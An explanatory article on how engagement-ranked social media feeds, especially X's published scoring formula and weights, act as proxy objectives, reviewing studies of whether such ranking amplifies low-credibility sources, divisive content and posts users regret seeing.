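# Engagement-ranked feeds as evidence about optimizing proxy objectives

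## How feeds are ranked, and what counts as fabricated content

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a platform shows a user. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. During the 2010s the large platforms moved to engagement-based ranking, in which a model predicts how each user will react to each post and the posts with the strongest predicted reactions go to the top. Engagement means recorded actions on a post, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. It is a proxy for things that are harder to record, such as users' satisfaction or the quality of public information. Billions of people have used these feeds for years, so they are a very large real-world case of a system maximizing a proxy for what people want. Critics say that ranking by engagement favours false posts. Whether the evidence supports them depends partly on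 what researchers count as false and what they compare a ranked feed with, and researchers differ on both.

### From request to feed

Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compared the feeds of Facebook, X, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. All five select candidate posts, rank them, and assemble a feed from the ranked list. The most detailed public account of one such system is the documentation X (2026) released with the code for its For You feed.

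When a user opens that feed, the system first fetches the user's recent actions and list of followed accounts. It then gathers candidates from two pools, recent posts from followed accounts and posts from everyone else. To search the second pool, a model turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. In the version Twitter (now X) described in 2023, this stage cut hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500. A first set of filters drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

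A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability p_k that the user will take each action k. X lists fifteen actions. Most are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author or simply pausing on the post. Four are signs of dislike: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system combines the predictions into one score:

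S = Σ w_k p_k

Each w_k is a weight that sets how much action k counts. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. A filter then removes unsuitable posts. X's description of this filter lists deleted posts, spam, violence and gore, but not false claims. The system adds advertisements last. In 2023 the sequence took under 1.5 seconds on average and ran about five billion times a day.

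Changing the weights can reverse the order in which a user sees two posts, even when the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like post A and a 1% chance that they will reply to it. For post B, it predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 2, A scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 and B scores 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, so A comes first. If the weight of a reply rises to 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34, so B comes first.

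The network learns the probabilities from records of what users did with earlier posts, while the company chooses the weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as a judgment by the platform. Companies often change the weights. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, observed that Twitter stored its weights apart from its code because it adjusted them so frequently. In August 2026, 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quoted Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the company had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends to show users less material designed to make them angry.

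Companies also choose which actions to predict, where candidates come from and what the filters remove. Some add signals unrelated to the user's reactions. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2022 synthesis of research on such systems, gives the credibility of a post's source as one example. The choice of actions depends on the product. *Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (Habib, Stoldt and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube's published documents point to heavy reliance on watch time, since people watch far more often than they press a button, and that Reddit predicts whether a user will view, vote, comment or subscribe.

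Habib and colleagues caution that a post with twice the engagement score is unlikely to have twice the reach, because the score only determines how the post ranks against others in one person's feed. Small changes in weights can therefore have large effects on reach or almost none, and it is impossible to predict which from the formula alone.

### Engagement as a proxy objective

Engagement serves in this formula as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of the target, which is what its designers or users care about. For example, the manager of a telephone help desk wants staff to solve callers' problems, but can easily count only how many calls each person finishes in an hour. At first the count is informative, since capable staff do get through more calls. But once the manager ties bonuses to it, staff start cutting difficult calls short, the count climbs,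 and it no longer indicates who solves problems. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes it. The law alone doesn't determine how wide the gap becomes, or whether callers end up worse off than they would have been with no measure at all, because both depend on the case.

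Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely a user was to click on them. Narayanan recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that misleading and sexualized thumbnails then became ubiquitous, and the company switched to predicted watch time. Watch time was a better proxy than clicks, but it was still a proxy.

Narayanan argues that companies rank feeds by engagement because clicks and pauses give them immediate feedback on every post. A company may want loyal users, advertising income or some civic good, but these goals can't guide a program's choice between two posts, because nobody has a good way to trace that choice to a result months later. Engagement also produces an enormous amount of data. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves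 a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Asking people directly is slower, and Edelson and colleagues knew of no platform that asks users after every item whether they liked it.

The other reason is that platforms sell their users' attention to advertisers, and how they charge for it shapes the proxy. YouTube and TikTok typically charge for each view of an advertisement, which makes long sessions valuable. Facebook and X more often charge when a user does something, such as clicking a link, which makes active users more valuable than passive ones. Edelson and colleagues conclude that feed algorithms are "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second".

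If engagement tracks advertising income closely but users' satisfaction only loosely, a feed full of posts that people regret seeing may be a success by the company's own standard. The fault then lies in the company's choice to pursue income rather than users' satisfaction. Goodhart's law describes a different failure, in which engagement stops tracking even the goal the company adopted it to measure. A feed can have both problems, and evidence that users are unhappy is not enough to tell them apart.

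### Four things that share the name "misinformation"

Fabricated content, in the strict sense, is a post whose central claim, image or video is invented or verifiably false, such as a doctored photograph of a flooded hospital. A low-credibility source is an account, page or website that repeatedly publishes false claims, though some of its posts, such as weather forecasts, may be accurate.

Misleading content arranges true material so that it suggests something false. A post might report how many people died in the week after a vaccination but leave out how many people of the same age die in an ordinary week. A related category is what platforms call borderline content, which comes near to breaking their rules without clearly doing so. Narayanan notes that platforms increasingly rank such posts lower without announcing it, instead of deleting them.

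Divisive content is angry, partisan or hostile to political opponents, and it may be entirely accurate.

Most studies measure low-credibility sources. Li and Gao, who label posts by the websites they link to, explain that researchers have no agreed definition of misinformation at the level of the single claim. They add that when a system ranks a new post, no verdict on its truth exists yet, but the credibility of its source is already available. Labeling by source also takes less work, because researchers can use one rating of a website to label every post that links to it, instead of checking millions of claims one at a time.

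Labelling posts by their source counts an accurate weather forecast as a bad post if its publisher is rated unreliable, and misses a doctored photograph if a friend uploads it without a link. Source labels are well suited to showing whether a ranking favours certain publishers, but they are weaker evidence about fabricated posts.

Studies of divisive content are even less direct evidence about falsehood. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* examines posts that are angry, partisan or hostile to the other political side. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) measures toxic, polarizing and politically slanted posts on X. A ranking could promote all of these without showing more fabrications, so a finding about anger supports a conclusion about falsehood only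 if separate evidence connects the two.

### Amplified relative to what?

Exposure is the number or share of posts of a given kind that users see. Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking gives those posts compared with a stated baseline:

amplification = (exposure in the ranked feed ÷ exposure in the baseline − 1) × 100%

The choice of baseline can change the answer completely, a problem that Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, raise against proposals to write the word into law. Suppose that 6 of every 100 posts in a user's ranked feed come from low-credibility sources. With invented figures for four possible baselines, the calculation gives:

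| Baseline | Low-credibility posts per 100 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| The user's chronological feed | 4 | +50% |
| The user's ranked feed in its first days, before the system learned the user's interests | 5 | +20% |
| Ranked feeds of politically balanced accounts | 8 | −25% |
| A random draw from all of the day's posts | 2 | +200% |

Studies of ranked feeds most often use a chronological feed as the baseline. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the chronological one, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) uses that group as its control. A result of 50% in that paper means users with the ranked timeline were 50% more likely than the control group to encounter a given set of posts.

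Other baselines isolate other effects. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses the early phase of each automated account's own feed as one of its baselines, which shows how the feed changes as the system learns the account's interests. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X, compares the feeds of left-leaning and right-leaning accounts with those of balanced ones. Because all of these feeds are ranked, the comparison can show that the system treats the two sides differently, but it would show no amplification if ranking doubled everyone's exposure to low-credibility sources.

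A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either. Stray and colleagues point out that it rewards accounts that post often, has no defence against spam, and can contain a higher proportion of borderline posts than a ranked feed. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item in chronological order would be useless. On X, the chronological feed contains only followed accounts, while about half of the ranked feed in 2023 came from accounts the user did not follow, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the ordering with the effect of the wider pool of accounts.

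The measured effect also depends on how posts are counted. If ranking keeps the user in the table scrolling through 200 posts instead of 100, the user sees 12 low-credibility posts instead of the 4 in the chronological feed. The number of such posts rises by 200%, while their share of the feed rises by 50%, from 4% to 6%. Grouping can also affect the result. In the Twitter study, the amplification of individual politicians was not associated with their party, but amplification could still differ between parties when each was measured as a group.

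### Kinds of evidence

Audits record what a platform shows to particular accounts. Some use sock puppets, which are automated accounts that researchers control. Sock puppets allow clean comparisons but may not behave as people do. Other audits recruit volunteers to capture real behaviour, but researchers cannot control each person's history and habits. Platform data can show what millions of real users saw, but not what the same users would have seen under another ranking, and the company usually decides who can access it. Internal documents reveal what staff measured and intended, but only a selection of them leaks, and outsiders can rarely check the underlying data.

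Randomized experiments can establish cause because they assign users to different feeds by chance. Morosini and colleagues consider experiments run by the platforms themselves the strongest design, but say they are rare and depend on the company's consent. Even a perfect experiment of this kind does not measure what would happen if the whole platform switched, because it changes the feed for only a small group while publishers keep writing for the ranking everyone else has.

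## The scoring formula and how it can favour low-credibility posts

X is a useful case because it has published both its ranking code and the weights. It released a first version in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. It withheld the data and many of the parameters, but *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, recounts that Jeff Allen, a former data scientist at Facebook, found the weights in an accompanying text file. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like counted half as much as one retweet. Twitter had updated the file by the time Narayanan analysed the formula for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new weights as 13.5 for a reply, 12 for a click through to a profile, 1 for a retweet (now "repost")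 and 0.5 for a like.

In January 2026 X released the code of a rebuilt system, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes a promise by Elon Musk, X's owner, to publish updates every four weeks. The new system makes its predictions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from the language model Grok. It still ranks posts by a weighted sum. X published the new weights on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives these values:

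| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote (repost with a comment) or send in a private message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share in another way | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Click on a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
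| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

X has kept changing the weights. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, and that the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps.

### What the weights multiply

The weights in the August code apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of likes and reports. Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X added a note the next day to remind them how the weights apply. According to Antipov, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, the predicted like adds 0.025 to the score, while a report a thousand times less likely subtracts about 0.012.

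The same caution applies to the top of the table. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays Business Insider's reading of the code and describes the system as focused mainly on driving shares, because a copied link has 40 times the weight of a like. But if viewers are 40 times as likely to press "like" as to copy a link, the two actions contribute equally to the score.

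None of the weights depends on whether a post is true. The safety models that X listed in its 2023 release detect sexual and abusive material. The August 2026 code includes a label for posts that break X's rules on civic integrity. Antipov notes that this label can confine a post to its author's own page, but that restriction is separate from the score. A false post and a true post with the same predicted reactions get the same score if neither has a label.

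### Two posts and three reply weights

Suppose that the model compares two posts for the same viewer. The probabilities here are invented. Post A has a 2% chance of a reply, a 10% chance of a repost and a 30% chance of a like. Post B has only half A's chance of a reply, 1%, but twice its chance of a repost, 20%, and of a like, 60%. With the weights of 13.5, 1 and 0.5, the scores are:

A = 13.5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.52

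B = 13.5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.135 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.635

B comes first, although replies supply only about a fifth of its score and more than half of A's. Its one-click reactions make up for the missing replies. The weights of a repost and a like stayed the same from the first 2023 file to August 2026, so changing the reply weight alone shows how each version would have ranked the pair:

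| Version | Reply weight | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First file, 2023 | 27 | 0.79 | 0.77 | A |
| Updated file, 2023 | 13.5 | 0.52 | 0.635 | B |
| August 2026 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | B |

Post A ranks above post B only if a reply has a weight above 25, so each cut to the reply weight since the first file has helped B. If low-credibility sources tend to publish posts like B, the formula gives them more exposure than one that weighted replies more heavily would.

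### A fixed exchange rate between likes and replies

Li and Gao call the property that lets B win "engagement fungibility". Goods are fungible when one can replace another at a fixed rate, as two five-dollar notes replace a ten. The 2023 formula weighted likes and replies 0.5 to 13.5, or 1 to 27, so 27 extra percentage points of like probability made up for one lost point of reply probability. In August 2026 the ratio was 1 to 10. Both versions apply the same ratio to every post, including posts that nobody is likely to answer.

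Li and Gao prove that any rule with fixed exchange rates ranks posts exactly as some weighted sum would, and that only one set of weights produces that ranking, apart from multiplying them all by the same number. On a graph with the probability of a like on one axis and the probability of a reply on the other, the slope of a line through all the posts with the same score is the exchange rate. If the rate never changes, the lines for different scores are straight and parallel, as they are for a weighted sum. Changing the weights changes the slope but keeps the lines straight. To make a like count for less when few replies are likely, a platform needs a different kind of formula that produces curved lines.

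This result concerns only the formulas, so it would hold even if every post on X were true. It matters for misinformation only if unreliable sources draw a different mix of reactions than reliable ones do. Li and Gao expect this because of dual-process theory in psychology, which separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. They class likes and reposts as fast because each takes one click, and replies and quotes as slow because the user has to read the post and write something.

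The weak point of this division is that a reply can also be a hasty insult. Li and Gao offer some support for it. Longer posts, and posts by authors whom many users have added to lists, draw relatively more replies, while posts in capital letters draw relatively more reposts. Angry or disgusted language is also associated with reposts, but only slightly. Li and Gao repeated their main test with three other ways of dividing the actions and found an effect in the same direction each time.

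### Rebuilding the ranker

Testing a new formula on X itself would require the company's cooperation, so Li and Gao built a simulation. They started from a public collection of 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election, written between May and November of that year, when the 2023 system was in use. To label posts, they checked links against Iffy+, a list of unreliable websites, and a list of mainstream news outlets that they compiled by hand. Only about one post in ten contains a link, and they labelled 0.82% of all posts low-credibility and 1.38% high-credibility.

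They then trained a neural network of the same design as Twitter's 2023 ranker to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes. Their version uses 18 facts about the author, the post and the time of posting, whereas Twitter's used several thousand, including facts about the viewer. It therefore makes one set of predictions per post, while X makes a new set for every viewer.

The simulation gives each post exposure in proportion to its score and then draws reactions at random from the predicted probabilities. Li and Gao adjusted three parameters so that the simulated numbers of replies matched the real ones. After that, they changed only the scoring formula.

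As a check, they compared the simulated exposure of 18,884 labelled original posts with the posts' actual impressions, the number of times X displayed them. Low-credibility posts received 22.1% of the exposure in the simulation and 20.6% of the impressions on X. The simulation matched X less closely in how concentrated exposure was. The most-seen tenth of the posts received 98.1% of impressions on X, but 82.5% of exposure in the simulation.

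### Fewer replies for the same engagement

High-credibility posts draw more engagement overall, so Li and Gao compared posts with equal totals. Low-credibility posts received on average 1.6 replies, 3.7 reposts and 8.1 likes, while high-credibility posts received 2.1 replies, 3.2 reposts and 8.0 likes. Excluding likes, replies made up 33.0% of engagement with the average low-credibility post and 46.4% with the average high-credibility post.

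This is the best-supported of Li and Gao's findings, because it comes directly from the records, without simulation. Their ranker also learned the difference. For the matched posts, it predicted a 24% chance of a reply for low-credibility posts and 28% for high-credibility ones, while its predictions for reposts and likes were slightly higher for low-credibility posts.

### New weights or a new formula

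The obvious remedy is to raise the weight of replies. Li and Gao tried 2,083 sets of weights and measured the "credibility gap" for each, which is the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts. Low-credibility posts start out with less exposure, so the gap is negative. When Li and Gao say a change "narrows" the gap, they mean that it makes the gap more negative, putting low-credibility posts further behind.

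Of the re-weightings, 74.3% widened the gap, which helped low-credibility posts. Halving the reply weight did so too. Ignoring likes and reposts helped high-credibility posts, but only 6.9% as much as Li and Gao's own rule did. The best set of weights reached 74.6% of that rule's effect by counting only quotes, which would produce a very different feed. Among the weights that kept posts close to their published order, the best reached 24.3%.

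X's August 2026 weights made no statistically detectable difference to the gap. The cut in the reply weight did affect posts A and B, but this comparison also raised the weight of a quote from the 2 that Li and Gao had assumed to 5, which may have offset the cut. Their model also predicts only four actions. It leaves out copying a link, which now has the largest positive weight and takes no more thought than a repost.

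Li and Gao's alternative keeps the weighted sum S and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1:

S′ = S × σ((S_slow − θ) / c)

S_slow is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, and θ is a threshold. The function σ rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when S_slow equals θ. The constant c sets how gradual the rise is. In the main test, θ was 1 and c was 0.5. With these values and the 2023 weights, the multiplier is 0.19 for post A, whose S_slow is 0.27, and 0.15 for post B, whose S_slow is 0.135. A then scores 0.098 and B scores 0.096, so A moves narrowly ahead with the weights unchanged.

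In the simulation, this rule cut the low-credibility share of total exposure by 5.0% with a threshold of 1 and by 8.1% with a threshold of 2. These cuts are relative, so a share of 20% would fall to about 18.4% in the second case. High-credibility posts gained the exposure that low-credibility posts lost. Li and Gao found no predicted loss of engagement, and with a threshold of 1 the expected engagement per view rose by 17%. The top-scoring 10% of posts stayed the same, because the rule mainly reorders the middle of the ranking. This protects a platform's engagement but may also limit the benefit, because a small minority of posts on X gets nearly all the impressions and reordering the middle might change little of what people see.

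The rule also affects many high-credibility posts, cutting the scores of 47.3% of them by more than half, compared with 63.4% of low-credibility posts.

### How much of the effect comes from replies

High-credibility posts have more predicted engagement of every kind, so almost any demanding threshold might favour them. To test this, Li and Gao built a control version of the rule that required likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes. The original rule had changed the gap by 37.8, and the control changed it by 12.1 less. On those figures, about two-thirds of the effect did not depend on requiring replies and quotes.

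The design of the simulation probably contributes to this. Exposure in the simulation is proportional to the score, so any rule that widens the gap between high and low scores gives more exposure to the posts that already score highest. In a real feed, the score affects exposure only by setting the order of posts. Li and Gao acknowledge a version of this problem for their strictest thresholds, so they report the benefit as a share of a fixed total. They also show that the two rules act on different posts. Their rule pushes down posts that depend on one-click reactions, while the control pushes them up. The mix of reactions therefore matters, but less than the headline comparison suggests.

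The result kept the same direction in all 46 variations that Li and Gao tried, including other time periods, larger training sets and different prediction models. One variation replaced the older type of network with a transformer, as X did in 2026. For this check they used a related rule, in which a post with no expected replies or quotes scores zero, and compared scores without running the full simulation. The transformer produced the largest effect of the three model types they tested. It differed from X's transformer, which also draws on each user's past actions.

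These estimates all cover a single step. The ranker does not learn from the feed it has created, the simulated users never change, and nobody rewrites posts to suit the new rule. Li and Gao argue that their rule would be hard to game because replies take effort to produce. There is some reason to doubt this, because Mick reports that X now labels posts designed to attract replies. According to X's description, such posts get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that this was active. Another label is for replies written by AI.

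Mick also found a rule that X had written but left switched off. It would cut a post's score by 70% if the post came from an account the viewer does not follow and drew more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. In Li and Gao's matched sample, low-credibility posts averaged about 46 reposts per 100 likes and high-credibility posts 40, so the rule would probably lower the scores of both.

### An advantage without a larger audience

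On X, the average low-credibility post in the sample of 18,884 received about a third of the impressions of the average high-credibility post (ratio 0.334, 95% interval 0.223 to 0.508). Even among posts with equal total engagement, low-credibility posts had a lower average weighted score, 3.94 against 4.42. When Li and Gao write that the formula gives misinformation an advantage, they mean that such posts get more exposure than they would under a rule that required replies or quotes. Their baseline is another scoring formula. The result doesn't show that low-credibility posts reach more people than high-credibility posts, or that they would do worse in a chronological feed.

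It also concerns sources, and the pattern differs for individual claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 labelled posts, without telling it how credible the sources were. Their rule pushed the misleading posts down slightly less than the others. They also found 851 posts in the collection with at least one Community Note, a correction written and rated by X users. These posts depended less on one-click reactions than similar posts without notes, so the rule would have pushed them down less. One possible reason is that people reply to false claims to dispute them.

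Li and Gao could rank misleading posts lower only by adding a second model that evaluated the text itself. They trained it on the 400 rated posts. When they gave it a small weight, the combined rule kept most of the original rule's effect on posts that depend on one-click reactions. At full weight, the text model undid that effect because the posts it flagged tended to be the ones that drew replies.

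## What users engage with and what they say they want

A ranker could predict every like, reply and pause correctly and still produce a feed that its users would rather not have, because people often do things they would not choose on reflection. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies almost entirely on revealed preferences.

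### A user with two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a company that cared only about its users' happiness would still produce feeds they regret if it judged that happiness by their behaviour. Their argument differs from the common explanation that companies put advertising income ahead of their users. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

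In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive side and a reflective side of the user share control. If a post appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what the impulsive side will do there. The researchers treat the reflective side's judgment as the user's real preference.

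Four numbers describe a visit. While the user is still interested, each post is worth v on average to the reflective side. Looking at a post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. After each post there is a probability q that the reflective side wants another. Finally, p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive side, a quality that Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The expected number of posts seen, T, and the user's own valuation of the visit, S, are:

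T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term of T is the number of posts the user wanted to see. The second is the number the user sees after that, when the reflective side wants no more and each further post only takes up time. If S would be negative, the user stays away and T falls to zero.

The table applies these formulas to five invented feeds, with W set to 1:

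| Feed | p | q | v | Posts seen (T) | User's valuation (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.833 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| More posts worth seeing | 0 | 0.875 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Padded posts | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 10 | 2 |

If a company can change only p and keeps whatever lengthens visits, it moves from the first feed to the third. Visits double in length while the user's valuation falls from 5 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any starting values at which the user would visit, when only moreishness varies, the feed that maximizes time spent is worth zero to the user. If p increases any further, the user quits, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses.

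Measuring behaviour more accurately doesn't solve this. The second and fourth feeds both produce visits of eight posts, so average visit length is the same for both, but the user values one at 2 and the other at 8. The padded feed, like a series of long instructional videos that replaces one short one, shows that engagement can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse.

Engagement can also be a good proxy. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing it leaves users close to their best outcome if no posts make it very hard to stop scrolling and all are worth about the same. They suggest that companies check whether a feed meets those conditions by asking users after a visit how satisfied they were and comparing the answers with the length of the visit. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, that would suggest the posts are valuable but make it hard to stop scrolling.

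The model simplifies by treating engagement as time spent, whereas X adds up predicted reactions, and by assuming that users know on average how a visit will turn out. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested the model's central idea with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained models to predict both answers. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing it by actual preference, by ideal preference or at random.

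The two models would have picked different articles for 2,504 participants. Of those who received the actual-preference article, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% for the ideal-preference article. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. Readers of the ideal-preference article felt more strongly that it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20 on a seven-point scale) and would pay about a fifth more for the service, but they enjoyed the article less (3.52 against 4.02). The experiment confirms that clicks and users' considered judgments can differ, but it doesn't settle which of those judgments a feed should serve.

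### Twitter's feed and its users' answers

In February 2023, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users for the audit they published as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. A browser extension hid the screen while it collected the first ten tweets from each participant's ranked feed. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated the two sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

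The researchers report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (both 0.24). Among political tweets, the effect on anger was 0.75.

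Readers felt worse about the other side after reading ranked tweets (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, because companies test how well feeds bring users back. Readers in fact reported more of all four emotions measured, with anger up by 0.27 and happiness by 0.12.

Users said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so users' behaviour supported it much more clearly than their answers did. The small positive result for tweets overall suggests that the ranking fails users mainly on politics.

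In an exploratory analysis, Milli, Carroll and colleagues then built a third feed from each person's roughly 20 tweets by keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

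When tweets were equally wanted, choosing the less hostile ones greatly reduced the hostility without the extra tilt towards the reader's own side. It is unclear how either version would work at full scale, since a platform chooses from far more than 20 tweets and Twitter's ranking had already picked half of the 20 in the study. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

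### Values on X in 2024

The Twitter audit used a chronological baseline, so it could not separate the effect of the ordering from that of the wider pool of accounts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided this problem by studying which posts X promoted into the For You feed from accounts the user followed. They collected feeds from 715 US users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They surveyed users about their values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on human ratings scored how strongly each post expressed those values.

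The researchers compared the order in which people ranked their values with the order in which those values appeared in posts. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation for posts by followed accounts was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation for the values that the ranking promoted was −0.150. The ranking promoted posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

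The correlation was negative for both parties but much more so for Democrats. Users' own reactions over the next 24 hours gave a possible reason:

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

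In a second, preregistered study, the correlation for promoted values was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). The evidence for a difference between the parties is therefore stronger than the evidence that the feed works against Republicans' values.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but the scoring formula can give them a much larger share of the score. If 7 of every 100 reactions are replies and X's predictions match these rates, the replies contribute 7 × 13.5 = 94.5 points under the 2023 weights. The other 93 reactions contribute 46.5 points if they are all likes and 93 if they are all reposts, so replies supply between half and two-thirds of the total. With the reply weight of 5 that X published in August 2026, they would supply between 27% and 43%.

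Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and X learns to predict more such replies and then shows them more of those posts. They say this loop still needs a causal test. The evidence from replies is thin, because the data on personal reactions cover only 961 events from 149 people. If 6.8% of the events were replies, there were about 65 replies. Epstein told 404 Media that the party difference might also arise because X carries more right-wing content overall.

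The strongest support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He said in the same article that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that the boost for replies to friends' posts cut it by an order of magnitude. He did not explain how X measured this.

### What a reply signifies

These findings conflict with Li and Gao's view that replies are a sign of reflection because they take effort to write. Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz call the tendency to engage more with opposing views the "confrontation effect". The journal that published their work (OBHDP, 2024) summarizes six studies in which posts that contradicted people's beliefs provoked outrage, and the outrage increased engagement. The data came from Twitter, Facebook and online experiments, according to Tulane University's *Rage clicks*.

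Earlier evidence from inside Twitter also suggests that a reply is a weaker sign of approval than a retweet. Milli, Belli and Hardt (*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, 2020) assumed that users who clicked "See less often" on a tweet did not value it. They used data on millions of users to estimate how likely people were to value a tweet given their other reactions to it. Of the three actions they compared, a retweet was the strongest evidence that a user valued the tweet, followed by a reply and then a click. Twitter's formula nevertheless gave replies far more weight than retweets. The weights need not follow the same order, since replies are rarer and a company may have other reasons to encourage them.

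Both sides of this dispute could be right, because people can put effort into replying to posts they wish they had never seen. An accurate report of a court ruling, for example, can draw hundreds of careful, furious replies. Li and Gao's evidence concerns the credibility of the source, while Epstein and colleagues' concerns the user's values. Rewarding replies might therefore show people fewer posts from low-credibility sources but more posts that make them angry.

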